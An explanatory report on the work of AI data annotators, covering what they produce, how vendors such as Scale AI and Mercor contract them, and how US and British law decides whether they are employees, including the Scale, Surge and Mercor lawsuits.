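# Data annotators for AI: legal status, pay, information and ownership of the work

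## Who labels data for AI, and who contracts with whom

Data annotation is the work of labelling, ranking, writing or recording material that developers use to train or test an AI system. A program that recognises pedestrians needs pictures with the pedestrians already marked. A chatbot needs examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Testing whether a system can handle a tax return requires tax problems with known solutions. "Annotator" here covers everyone who does this work, whatever their legal status, including people called labellers, raters, data workers, AI trainers or experts. The client is the company or laboratory that uses the data. It usually gets the data through a vendor, which recruits annotators and sells their work, often through its own platform.

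Pay for data annotators varies widely. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes both a Venezuelan in Medellín who earns a few cents a task and listings that offer experts $30 to $50 an hour. By November 2026, platforms were offering some professionals $100 an hour or more, according to *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026).

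### What annotators produce

The simplest output is a label on an image. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told AFP that labellers zoom into crime-scene photographs and outline the wounds on the dead so that an AI system can learn to write an autopsy report. The annotator's outline serves as the right answer. During training, the model predicts an outline, and a program measures how far it is from the annotator's and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Developers hold back some of the labelled material and use it later to test the model. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) describes this practice and most of the other kinds of work in the trade.

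A written prompt with an example answer works in much the same way, except that the annotator composes the target. An annotator might write "Summarise this lease for a tenant in five sentences" and then write the five sentences, which go into the training data in the annotator's own words. After its first round of training, a language model can only continue a text, so developers use thousands of such pairs to teach it to follow instructions.

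In the next step, ranking, the annotator sees a request, such as one for advice on a dispute with a landlord, and marks the better of two answers from the model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the published documentation for six families of language models, describes two ways developers use these rankings. Some fine-tune the chatbot directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Others use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer numerically, to widen the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. They then tune the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

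Experts write test problems to measure a model, and these problems lose most of their value once the model has seen the solutions in training. *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax-work benchmark from the large vendor Surge AI, has 50 simulated assignments and 1,789 files. In one assignment, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but did not warn her that her eligibility would end around the end of August 2027. Mathematicians do comparable work. The vendor Mercor's jobRxiv listing, *Mathematics Domain Expert*, asks senior researchers to write problem specifications with reference solutions and proofs, and to design benchmarks that show whether a model is improving.

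Anna's question also shows why clients pay for scoring rubrics. No answer key can list every acceptable letter to a client, so an expert lists what a good one must contain and assigns points. The rubric might give one point for finding that both dates qualify and two for the warning about August 2027, and deduct points for any invented rule. A person or another model then marks each answer against the rubric. The total is the result in a test and can serve as the reward in training. Careerflow's *The Hidden Human Labor Behind Every AI Breakthrough* lists rubric writing as contractor work, alongside basic labelling and building simulated software in which AI agents practise.

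Some annotators also make recordings. Oxford Economics gives the example of recording people at a computer as they debug code or switch between applications. A developer can use the recording to train an agent to do the same job by predicting each next step. Voice recordings usually need a second annotator, who transcribes the speech and tags sounds such as a siren or a laugh. Unlike a label, a recording contains something of the annotator, such as a voice, a face or a way of working.

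### From client to annotator

A laboratory might want several thousand rankings of its chatbot's answers to biology questions. Its own staff decide what counts as a better answer, what annotators see on the screen, and how much time and money to spend. The laboratory can then recruit annotators itself or go through a vendor, as Chalkidis notes.

If an AI laboratory sends labeling work to a vendor, the two companies sign a contract for data. Scale AI is one of the largest vendors, and its clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, according to Dawn. Scale runs a platform called Outlier, where people open an account and offer their expertise. Scale matches them to the tasks its clients have requested, collects the results and sells the finished data. A biologist who does a ranking task on Outlier has therefore accepted the platform's terms and normally has no contract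 with the laboratory. If the vendor passes part of the job to a subcontractor, the biologist's agreement is with the subcontractor.

| Link | Who signs with whom | Who sets the pay | Who knows the client's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client to vendor | The two companies | They negotiate a price for the data | Both |
| Vendor to subcontractor, if there is one | The two companies | The vendor, out of what the client pays | The vendor, and the subcontractor if the vendor discloses it |
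| Vendor or subcontractor to annotator | The annotator and the company immediately above | That company, through its advertised rate | The company; often not the annotator |
| Requester to annotator on an open crowd platform | Each accepts the platform's terms | The requester, task by task | The requester; the annotator sees what the requester chooses to show |

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting on the company's financial documents. At that average, a client pays about $150 for every $100 an annotator receives. The share on any one project may be quite different, and an annotator has no way to check it.

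A laboratory is linked to its annotators only through its contract with the vendor. If it wants them to earn a certain rate, or to know what the data is for, it has to write that into the contract and make sure the vendor passes it on.

### Crowds, offices and expert networks

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the model for the open crowd platform. Amazon launched it in 2005 as a marketplace where "requesters" posted small tasks and anyone Amazon approved could pick them up. The tasks included surveys, transcription, content moderation, AI training and some government work. More than 500,000 people had once signed up, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Kauffman worked on the platform full time from 2015 and later organised its workers. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) reports that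 workers came from over 190 countries. They had no fixed hours, and a requester might deal with hundreds of them without speaking to any.

Amazon stopped taking new customers for Mechanical Turk in July 2026 and closed the platform on 30 September, about five weeks after the news broke. It gave no specific reason. TechSpot points to business lost to Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, and to doubts about the data. In a 2023 study that it cites, 46 percent of the platform's workers were using generative AI to do their tasks, which gave clients paying for human judgement little reason to return. Other platforms still use the crowd method. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan in AFP's report, was working for five labelling platforms at once.

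Outsourcing firms organise the work more like a call centre. They rent an office, hire people for shifts, train them on one client's guidelines and supervise them. This suits large volumes of standard work and material that a client does not want on strangers' home computers. In India, such jobs have become a significant source of employment in smaller cities, according to Ananthu C U (2026), in *iMerit’s Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India’s data annotation jobs*. iMerit, which Basu leads, has a speciality in medical images and now belongs to the outsourcing company EXL. This part of the trade is the hardest to measure because companies tend to publish counts of platform accounts, which exclude shift workers in offices.

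Some vendors specialize in vetted experts. They check the credentials of professionals such as lawyers, doctors and programmers, often test them, and then offer them remote work by the project. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 and calls them "labor middlemen" between professionals and companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Most of the largest vendors are American, according to ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), and they recruit and sell well beyond the United States. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

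### How many annotators there are

Headline figures for the number of annotators need careful interpretation. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts are "in our network getting paid" to train AI models. Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI* reports that a year earlier the company said it had just over 30,000 current contractors and paid them a total of more than $1.5 million a day. That is about $50 per contractor per day, so at expert rates even these current contractors worked only an hour or two a day on average.

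The five million can't all be doing regular paid work. Sacra, a private research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. If two thirds of that goes to contractors, five million people would receive an average of about $400 a year. The figure makes more sense as a count of everyone who has ever joined. *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework* (Fortson, 2025) reports that Surge AI has hired a million people, and the same doubt applies to that figure.

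Oxford Economics estimates that annotation gave about 200,000 people in the United States some income in 2024 and supported a further 9,000 full-time jobs. The first figure is corrected for people who work on several platforms, in an attempt to count people rather than accounts. Scale's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) states that the company commissioned the study, and the estimate is based partly on Scale's own data. AFP puts the number of annotators worldwide in the millions, which is plausible but imprecise. Estimates of the market are similarly uncertain. Oxford Economics puts global revenue in 2024 at $8.2 billion to $15.1 billion, while the consultancy Grand View Research, which AFP quotes, puts data labelling at $3.8 billion in the same year. The two presumably define the industry differently.

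The profile of these workers depends on the country and platform studied. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed "click workers" from 30 countries, found that they were mostly between 18 and 30, lived mostly in low-wage countries and earned little for their level of education. Oxford Economics surveyed 914 Americans on Outlier and found a median age between 35 and 44. Of the respondents, 84 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 percent had other professional or academic activities. The survey covers one vendor's platform in one rich country, so it is a poor guide to workers in outsourcing offices or on platforms that pay cents per task.

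### The move towards expert work

Since 2025, spending on data labelling has shifted quickly towards specialists. Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million a year later and $3 billion in October 2026. This is partly because models have improved. Finding a mistake in a good model's chemistry takes a chemist, whereas a student can tell whether a photograph shows a bicycle. Developers also use models for much of the routine judging, which involves comparing answers against written objectives, so people are left with the work that models do badly or that nobody has written down yet. Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on this feedback from models.

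Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have even one task with five or more benchmark questions. Mercor sells benchmarks, so it has an incentive to advertise this gap, but the count helps explain why vendors now recruit accountants and investment bankers. Outsourcing firms are moving in the same direction. Basu expects Indian annotators to shift from routine labelling to evaluating models and red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find problems before the public encounters them.

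It is unclear how long the demand will last. About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to Weinberg and Hornstein in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. With so few buyers, one client's decision can eliminate many projects at once. Mercor is looking for other customers, including banks. It has also bought a company that builds simulated workplaces for AI agents, which some researchers think could replace part of the human feedback. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes the situation of professionals whom start-ups pay to teach AI to do their jobs.

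The chain of contracts raises the same four questions for a $100-an-hour lawyer and a labeller in Nairobi. The first is whether the annotator is an employee or a contractor when one company signs the agreement and another writes the instructions. Workers have already sued Scale AI over this. The second is how much an hour of work pays after counting the waiting and unpaid training that American annotators describe in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The third is who owns a proof, a rubric or a recorded voice after it has passed through two or three companies. The fourth is how much the annotator can find out about the client and the product, since confidentiality terms may hide both.

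## Employee or contractor: how the law decides

An annotator who opens an account on a platform such as Outlier normally accepts terms that classify them as an independent contractor. In law, a contractor runs a business and sells its services, while an employee works in somebody else's business. Courts in the United States and Britain give more weight to how the work is done in practice than to the wording of these terms. A vendor that has misclassified employees as contractors may owe years of back pay.

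### What turns on the answer

In California, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, breaks, prompt payment, reimbursement of expenses and accurate payroll records, but contractors are not, according to *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which is suing Scale and Surge on behalf of annotators. Tax, insurance and bargaining rights also depend on status, though partly under separate laws with their own tests.

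| | Employee in California, 2026 | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | At least $16.90 for each hour worked | None |
| Overtime | Time and a half after 8 hours in a day or 40 in a week | None |
| Breaks | Ten paid minutes for every four hours, plus an unpaid meal break in longer shifts | None |
| Expenses | The employer repays necessary costs | The contractor bears them and may deduct them from taxable income |
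| Payroll tax | Employer and employee each pay 7.65 percent | The contractor pays both shares |
| Insurance | The employer funds cover for injury and unemployment | The contractor buys any cover privately |
| Bargaining | Federal law protects organising and obliges the employer to bargain with a union that most workers choose | No such protection, and contractors who agree on a common rate risk a price-fixing claim |

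The minimum wage matters even to an expert on $100 an hour. California courts don't let an employer average well-paid hours with unpaid ones, so a vendor that required a two-hour unpaid qualification test would owe an employee at least $33.80 for it. Federal law is looser because it averages pay over all the hours worked in a week. At $100 an hour, that average would usually stay above the federal minimum even with the test included.

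Contractors pay more Social Security and Medicare tax than employees. On $20,000 of earnings, an employee pays $1,530 and the employer pays the same amount. A contractor with no expenses pays the full tax of about $2,800, but can deduct half of it from taxable income.

### California's ABC test

California presumes that a worker is an employee. Under section 2775 of its Labor Code, a company that wants to treat someone as a contractor has to prove three things, as set out in King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by a law firm that represents employees:

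- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

If the company fails to prove any one of these, the worker is an employee.

Suppose a former teacher in Fresno ranks chatbot answers for a vendor at $25 an hour. The vendor sets the rate, takes periodic screenshots of her computer, stops paying for a task after 30 minutes, and sells the rankings to AI laboratories. She logs on when she likes, can skip tasks, and does similar work for a rival platform on Sundays.

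The evidence on limb A, control, is mixed because the teacher decides when she works, but the vendor decides much of how she works. The vendor's best argument is that any customer may specify what it is buying. A homeowner who chooses the colour of the paint, for example, doesn't become the painter's employer. This argument works quite well for the guidelines for ranking answers, since they define the product. It is less convincing for the screenshots and the timer, which the vendor uses to supervise her while she works. The vendor would probably lose on limb A, but the case would be much closer if the job had no surveillance or time limits.

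Limb B is harder for the vendor to satisfy. In *Dynamex* (2018), the Supreme Court of California adopted the ABC test for wage claims. It explained that a plumber who fixes a leak for a shop is working outside the shop's usual business, while a seamstress who sews dresses at home from a clothing manufacturer's cloth is working within the manufacturer's. The teacher is like the seamstress because she produces the rankings that the vendor sells.

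A vendor that sets the price, checks the work and sells the finished data under its own contract would find it difficult to argue that it is a marketplace whose business is introducing annotators to clients. That argument might work for a platform where the client posts the task, sets the pay and receives the result directly, as requesters did on Mechanical Turk.

Limb B also depends on who is hiring. A supermarket chain that pays a linguist to label 500 customer messages for an in-house chatbot has a fair argument that labelling is outside its business. An AI laboratory that recruits its own raters has a much weaker argument, because training and testing models is its business.

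Limb C requires the teacher to have a business of her own, and she doesn't have one. A California appeal court held in *Garcia v. Border Transportation Group* (2018) that the business must actually exist, so being free to start one is not enough. On Sundays she works through a second platform, but she has no clients, prices or advertising of her own. The vendor would have a better case with a freelance translator who has an established practice, but it would still have to satisfy limb B.

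Exemptions from the ABC test matter more for experts than for crowd workers. California applies an older test, named after the *Borello* case, to certain occupations, including practising lawyers and, under several conditions, freelance writers and translators. Under *Borello*, control is the most important of many factors, and failing any one of them does not decide the case. A vendor of expert work might try to fit its annotators into one of these exemptions, but a lawyer who writes scoring rubrics for a chatbot is arguably not practising law. Separately, a work-made-for-hire clause in the contract can make the commissioning company an employer for insurance purposes in California, whatever the result under the ABC test.

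### The vendors' case

Vendors argue that annotators are contractors because they choose their hours, may work for rivals and have no duty to accept tasks. *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App Based Contractor Work* (Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk, 2026) argues more generally that people doing app-based work can earn much of their income on one platform and still have real autonomy over when to work, which tasks to take and whether to take part at all.

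This fits annotators better than drivers, because an annotator can abandon a task halfway through without stranding a passenger. Most of the Americans Oxford Economics surveyed on Outlier also had another occupation or activity. *The DOL Just Flipped Its Contractor Test Back* (Gayed, 2026) cites a 2023 federal survey in which 80.3 percent of independent contractors preferred their arrangement to a traditional job. But that survey covers people who contract as their main job, including those who have their own customers and set their own prices, so it is weak evidence about people who label data on a vendor's terms.

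Here is how the three freedoms fare under the ABC test.

| The vendor's point | A: control | B: usual business | C: independent trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses her hours | Helps, but leaves open who controls how she works | No bearing | Little bearing |
| She may work for rivals | Helps somewhat | No bearing | Not enough unless she has a business of her own |
| She may refuse tasks | Helps, unless refusals cost her later work | No bearing | Little bearing |

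A vendor could grant all three freedoms in practice and still lose, because none of them changes what it sells. Ride-hailing and delivery companies had the same problem, and in 2020 they persuaded California's voters to pass Proposition 22. It exempts app-based drivers who meet certain conditions, but it does not cover annotators.

No rule prevents a company from letting employees choose their own hours, so the argument is also wrong to assume that flexibility and employment exclude each other. The obstacle is cost. A vendor that owed the minimum wage for every hour of waiting would probably limit how many people could log on at once, or move to shifts, and some annotators who now fit the work around children or another job would lose out. That is a serious reason to change the law or negotiate an exemption, but it has little bearing on how the present test applies.

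### The federal test, and the rule in force

US federal wage law uses a different test, known as economic reality. Workers are employees if they depend economically on a company for work, and contractors if they are in business for themselves. The statute, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, has not changed on this point, but the Labor Department keeps changing its interpretation of how to apply it.

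At the start of December 2026, the rule in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024) is still formally in effect. It considers six factors without giving them fixed weights: opportunity for profit or loss, investment, permanence, control, whether the work is integral to the business, and skill and initiative. The Department stopped applying the rule in its own investigations on 1 May 2025, according to Gayed. Brightmine's *DOL Proposes New(ish) Independent Contractor Rule* explains that investigators went back to using a 2008 fact sheet and a 2019 opinion letter.

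The U.S. Department of Labor announced the final replacement rule, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), on 19 November. It takes effect on 22 January 2027 and closely follows a 2021 framework. The change affects the Department's investigators more than it affects courts hearing private lawsuits, because those courts have to interpret the statute for themselves and have their own precedents.

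The two core factors, control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, matter most. If both indicate that the worker is an employee, or both indicate a contractor, that classification is very likely correct. The text that the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) proposed in February shows how this would work for the teacher in Fresno.

The control factor tends to favour the vendor. Choosing one's schedule, selecting projects and working for competitors are signs of a contractor, while contractual deadlines and quality standards favour neither side. The screenshots would still help the annotator, as would evidence that the vendor moves her between projects without asking, but the vendor starts from a better position than it does in California.

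The profit-or-loss factor, by contrast, points towards employee status. Under the proposed text, someone who can raise their earnings only by working more hours or working faster looks like an employee, and the teacher, on a fixed $25 an hour, fits that description. The Department gives the example of a construction worker on a fixed hourly rate who also part-owns a profitable food truck. The truck is a separate business, so it doesn't affect her status on the building site. By the same reasoning, the teacher's other earnings would not turn her ranking work into a business.

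With the core factors split, the remaining three become important:

- **Skill.** If the vendor teaches the teacher to rank answers through its own training modules, that suggests employment. A topologist who arrives with a doctorate and writes proofs looks more like a contractor.
- **Permanence.** Sporadic projects with an end date favour contractor status, and an open-ended relationship favours employment. An annotator's account may stay open for years while the projects last a few weeks, so either side could use this.
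- **Integration.** The Department contrasts a newspaper editor, who assigns, reviews and lays out articles alongside employees, with a freelance journalist who sends in a piece every two or three weeks. An annotator who reviews other annotators' work is closer to the editor. One who submits an occasional test problem is closer to the journalist.

Integration differs from limb B in California because the proposed text expressly separates it from how central the work is to the business. The argument that the teacher makes the very thing the vendor sells is therefore much weaker, and her federal case could go either way. A well-paid expert who negotiates a fee for occasional projects would probably be a contractor.

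The Labor Department's rule is roughly what business wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Expand Gig Worker Status Rules* (2026) described the proposal as making it easier for gig companies to classify workers as contractors, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the final version for letting companies hire contractors "with confidence". Lawyers at Michael Best warn in WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026) that the rule does not give every contractor relationship a safe harbour, and they expect such rules to keep shifting back and forth as administrations change. Actual practice also matters more than the wording of a contract, so a clause that allows work for rivals carries little weight if the vendor closes the accounts of people who use it.

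The federal rule does not override state law or change the tests for federal tax. The teacher could therefore be an employee under California wage law but a contractor under the federal Act. The vendor would then have to meet California's requirements.

### Britain's middle category

British law has a category between employee and self-employed, called "worker". Under section 230 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, it covers someone who has a contract to do work personally for another party, unless that party is a client or customer of a business the person runs. Workers get the minimum wage, paid holiday, rest breaks and protection from unlawful deductions. Only employees can claim ordinary unfair dismissal or a statutory redundancy payment.

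For an annotator in Leeds on the same terms as the teacher, the main questions would be whether she must do the work herself and whether the vendor is really her customer. If the platform vets people individually and forbids them to share an account, she probably must do the work herself. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled against Deliveroo riders who wanted collective bargaining, largely because they could send substitutes and the company did not police this.

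The leading case on worker status is *Uber v Aslam* (2021), in which the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers. The judges pointed out that Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalised drivers who refused too many trips, used ratings to manage them and restricted their contact with passengers. Much of this is also true of annotation, where the vendor sets the rate, scores the work and often keeps the client's name from the annotator. It would be much harder to show that a radiologist who quotes her own fee to several laboratories is a worker.

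An annotator can be a worker even if the vendor lets them turn down tasks. In *Nursing and Midwifery Council v Somerville* (2022), the Court of Appeal found that a man who sat on disciplinary panels was a worker during the hearings he accepted, although he was free to refuse any of them. It is less certain whether annotators' waiting time counts as work. Uber's drivers established that their time logged in and ready for a trip counted, but the court in that case left room for a different answer where people are genuinely available to several platforms at once, as annotators often are.

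An annotator in Britain can be entitled to the minimum wage without being an employee, which neither of the American tests allows. The European Union's Platform Work Directive presumes employment where there are signs of control. The International Labour Organization's Convention 193 now also addresses platform work.

### The lawsuits against Scale, Surge and Mercor

Steve McKinney, a former annotator for Scale, filed *McKinney v. Scale AI* in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. He sued Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives, including Scale's then-chief executive, Alexandr Wang. According to King & Siegel, the complaint called the company's control "Orwellian". It alleged that Scale's software took periodic screenshots, that Scale docked pay when a task took longer than its time estimate, and that it moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Clarkson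 adds claims for unpaid overtime, training time and expenses. In a separate case, Outlier workers alleged that they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards.

The wage case was heading for trial when the parties settled with the help of a retired judge. Scale denies liability but will pay $12.5 million into a fund for people who worked for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. That period starts about four years before the suit, which matches the longest time limit Clarkson gives for such claims. Annotators who lived elsewhere get nothing from this fund, even if they did the same work.

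The court has granted preliminary approval. The judge will decide on final approval after class members have had the chance to object or withdraw. King & Siegel reports no final approval, so annotators can't yet count on the money. Each person's share may be small. King & Siegel puts the workforce in the thousands, and if 10,000 people shared the fund equally after lawyers took a third, each would receive about $830.

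The settlement sets no precedent because no court decided whether Scale's annotators were employees. A judge who approves a class settlement has to consider whether it is fair to the people it binds, but does not have to decide whether they were employees. Even a verdict against Scale would not have bound other courts, because in California only the published decisions of higher courts do that. The next annotator who sues a vendor will have to prove the facts about control and argue the law from the beginning.

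King & Siegel reads the payment as a sign that Scale feared losing on the control and usual-business parts of the ABC test. That is plausible, given how the test applies to a company that sells labelled data. But companies also settle to avoid legal costs and the disclosure of internal documents. The $12.5 million was about 0.04 percent of the $29 billion at which Meta's investment valued Scale in 2025, small enough for settling to make sense even if Scale expected to win.

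King & Siegel also doesn't mention any promise by Scale to change how it classifies people. San Francisco obtained such a promise from a different company in October 2026. Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* reports that a gig staffing firm the city had sued over delivery drivers agreed to treat all its California workers as employees. The payment was far smaller than Scale's, but the promise may well be worth more to people who still work for the firm.

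The case against Surge AI is at an earlier stage. Clarkson filed it in San Francisco on 20 May 2025 as a proposed class action. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), the complaint accuses Surge of deliberately misclassifying annotators who worked on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI, and of gaining a "major windfall in labor costs". Neither Clarkson nor Bloomberg Law reports a ruling on the annotators' status. Surge also sells annotation, so it faces the same difficulty with limb B as Scale did.

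*White v. Mercor.io Corporation* is different because it is in federal court in Texas, where California's presumption of employment won't help most of the people concerned. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the allegation in the suit, which dates from 8 May 2026, that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. It mentions no ruling. Federal payroll tax has its own test, based on the company's right to control how someone works, and the new Labor Department rule does not change that test. Mercor's experts also tend to bring their own skills and have other careers. From what is public so far, this case looks harder for the annotators than the one against Scale.

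### Whose employee, when the work is outsourced

An annotator who wins employee status may still have to establish which company is the employer. If a laboratory buys from a vendor that uses a subcontractor, three companies have some influence over the annotator's work. Many legal systems allow joint employment, in which two companies employ the same person for the same work and can both be liable for wages. American courts commonly look at who can hire and fire, who supervises the work and sets the schedule, who decides the pay, and who keeps the employment records. In McKinney's case the question hardly mattered, because the settlement covers people who came to Scale through HireArt.

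The best-known litigation about an outsourced technology workforce is in Kenya and involves content moderators, who decide whether posts break Facebook's rules. Their job closely resembles annotation because people in an office apply a distant client's written categories to material on the client's own software. The moderators had employment contracts with Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, so their status as employees was never in doubt. They wanted to hold Meta responsible as well.

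Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions and his dismissal, which he linked to his attempt to organise a union. Meta replied that it was a foreign company with no operations in Kenya and that the Kenyan court had no power over it. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from the case.

A second group of more than 180 moderators sued in 2023, after Sama gave up content moderation and made them redundant. They alleged that Majorel, which took over the contract, was refusing to hire people who had worked for Sama. In an interim ruling that June, Justice Byram Ongaya treated Meta as the moderators' principal employer and Sama as its agent. He reasoned that the work was Meta's, the moderators did it with Meta's technology, and they had to meet Meta's standards for performance and accuracy.

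Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024, confirming that the claims could go ahead in Kenya. It did not decide whether Meta had broken the law, and the interim finding about who the employer was can still change at trial. Courts in other countries don't have to follow these rulings, but Ongaya's reasons for the interim finding would fit many annotation projects, where the laboratory writes the guidelines, designs the screen and measures each annotator's accuracy.

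Google's raters have raised the same question in the United States. They judge search results and the answers of Google's AI systems, usually as employees of outsourcing companies such as GlobalLogic or their subcontractors. The Alphabet Workers Union, which has organised some of them, holds Google responsible for their pay and conditions because it controls the work and the budget. Google says the outsourcing companies are the employers and set the conditions. The dispute intensified in 2025 when, during a conflict over pay and job security, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products.

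The closest American ruling involved other Google workers, a team in Texas that maintained content for YouTube Music through the outsourcing firm Cognizant. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for union disputes, found that Google was their joint employer, and in January 2024 it ordered the company to bargain with them. By the time the federal appeals court in Washington decided Google's appeal in early 2025, the Cognizant contract had ended, so the judges set the order aside as moot without deciding whether the Board had been right. Annotation projects are often much shorter than that contract, so many would end before a court could rule.

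A client can reduce its risk of being found to be the annotators' employer if it only accepts or rejects finished batches and lets the vendor decide who does the work, when, and under what supervision. Few AI laboratories would be happy with that, because they want to revise the guidelines halfway through, see each annotator's accuracy and remove people whose rankings look careless. Each of those powers improves the data but is also evidence that the laboratory is an employer.

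## Volunteers and research participants

Some data work is intentionally unpaid, such as reading sentences aloud for open speech collections or taking a vendor's entrance test in the hope of getting paid projects. In the United States, unpaid work is generally lawful when people give it freely to a charity or public body, but a company that depends on donated labour takes a legal risk. British courts look for a contract between the volunteer and the organisation, and a ruling in January 2026 made it easier for them to find one. Annotators who take part in a study may also be research subjects, which gives them separate rights whether or not they are paid.

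### Who may accept free work in the United States

The Fair Labor Standards Act defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work". Taken literally, this definition covers anyone who volunteers to serve food at a church supper. The exceptions depend mainly on who receives the work.

Charities have the most freedom to use unpaid annotators. Under the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #14A* (2015), people may volunteer for a non-profit if they do so freely, for a public-service, religious or humanitarian purpose, and neither expect nor receive pay. They typically work part-time and don't displace regular staff. They generally can't volunteer in a charity's commercial activities, such as a gift shop. A non-profit collecting recordings for a free Swahili speech dataset would easily meet these conditions. If it started selling labelled audio to AI companies in competition with the vendors,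 that part of its work would probably count as commercial.

State and local agencies can also accept volunteers. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Volunteers* (2016), allows them to cover volunteers' expenses and provide reasonable benefits or a nominal fee. An agency must not pressure people to take part, and its employees can't volunteer for the same type of work it pays them to do. A city hospital could therefore invite residents to label photographs of skin conditions, but not the nurses who already do this as part of their jobs.

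The Labor Department makes no exceptions to its rule that employees covered by minimum wage and overtime law cannot volunteer for private, for-profit employers, according to JD Supra's *Is Your Volunteer Really an Employee*. Texas A&M AgriLife's *Volunteer or Employee* states the rule more broadly, telling university staff that no one can volunteer for such a company.

In 1947 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Labor Standards Act does not cover a person who expects no pay and works "solely for his personal purpose or pleasure", even if somebody else profits. That probably explains why a chatbot user who clicks on the better of two answers is not the developer's employee. A teacher in Fresno does the same kind of ranking for $25 an hour, but the user came for an answer, can ignore the request and expects nothing in return for the click. If the developer recruited users to rank answers for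 ten hours a week in return for a free subscription, this exclusion would probably no longer apply.

The leading case on payment in kind is the US Supreme Court's *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation et al. v. Secretary of Labor* (1985). The foundation was a religious non-profit that ran service stations, hog farms, a motel and other businesses. About 300 "associates", most of them former addicts or offenders, staffed them. Instead of cash wages, each received food, clothing, shelter and other benefits worth a little over $200 a month. The associates insisted they were volunteers, and one testified that the thought of payment was "totally vexing to my soul".

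The Court unanimously held that the associates were employees. The test under the Act is economic reality. The associates depended on the foundation for long periods, in some cases for years, and expected the benefits in exchange for their work, so the benefits were wages in another form.

Their sincerity did not change the result. The US Supreme Court reasoned that if people could give up the Act's protection by calling themselves volunteers, employers could use their bargaining power to make them do so, and wages at competing businesses would fall. By the same logic, having annotators tick a box to confirm that they are volunteers would give a platform little protection in court. The Court added that its ruling did not threaten ordinary volunteering, because the Act covers only the commercial activities of religious organisations and only people who expect something in return.

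### Trainees and unpaid qualification tests

Courts treat trainees differently because the trainee, rather than the employer, may be the one who benefits. In *Walling v. Portland Terminal Co* (1947), a railroad gave prospective brakemen a course of seven or eight days, in which they watched at first and then did some real work under close supervision. Regular crews still did most of the work, and the trainees sometimes slowed them down. The US Supreme Court compared the course to a vocational school and held that the trainees were not employees because the railroad got no "immediate advantage" from their work.

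*Glatt v. Fox Searchlight Pictures* (Justia, 2015) concerned unpaid interns on the film *Black Swan*. The Labor Department wanted courts to apply six conditions to unpaid internships, including that the employer gained no immediate advantage. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that test and asked instead whether the intern or the company was the primary beneficiary, according to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Adopts The "Highly Individualized" Primary Beneficiary Test* (2015). Relevant factors include whether both sides understand that there is no pay, how closely the training resembles a course, and whether the intern displaces paid staff. The Department adopted this approach in 2018.

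The reasoning in both cases applies fairly well to hiring tests, though neither case involved one. Suppose a vendor asks every applicant to rank 40 pairs of chatbot answers, which takes two hours. If its own experts have already ranked those pairs, the vendor learns how good the applicant is but gets nothing it can sell, which is close to the situation in *Portland Terminal*.

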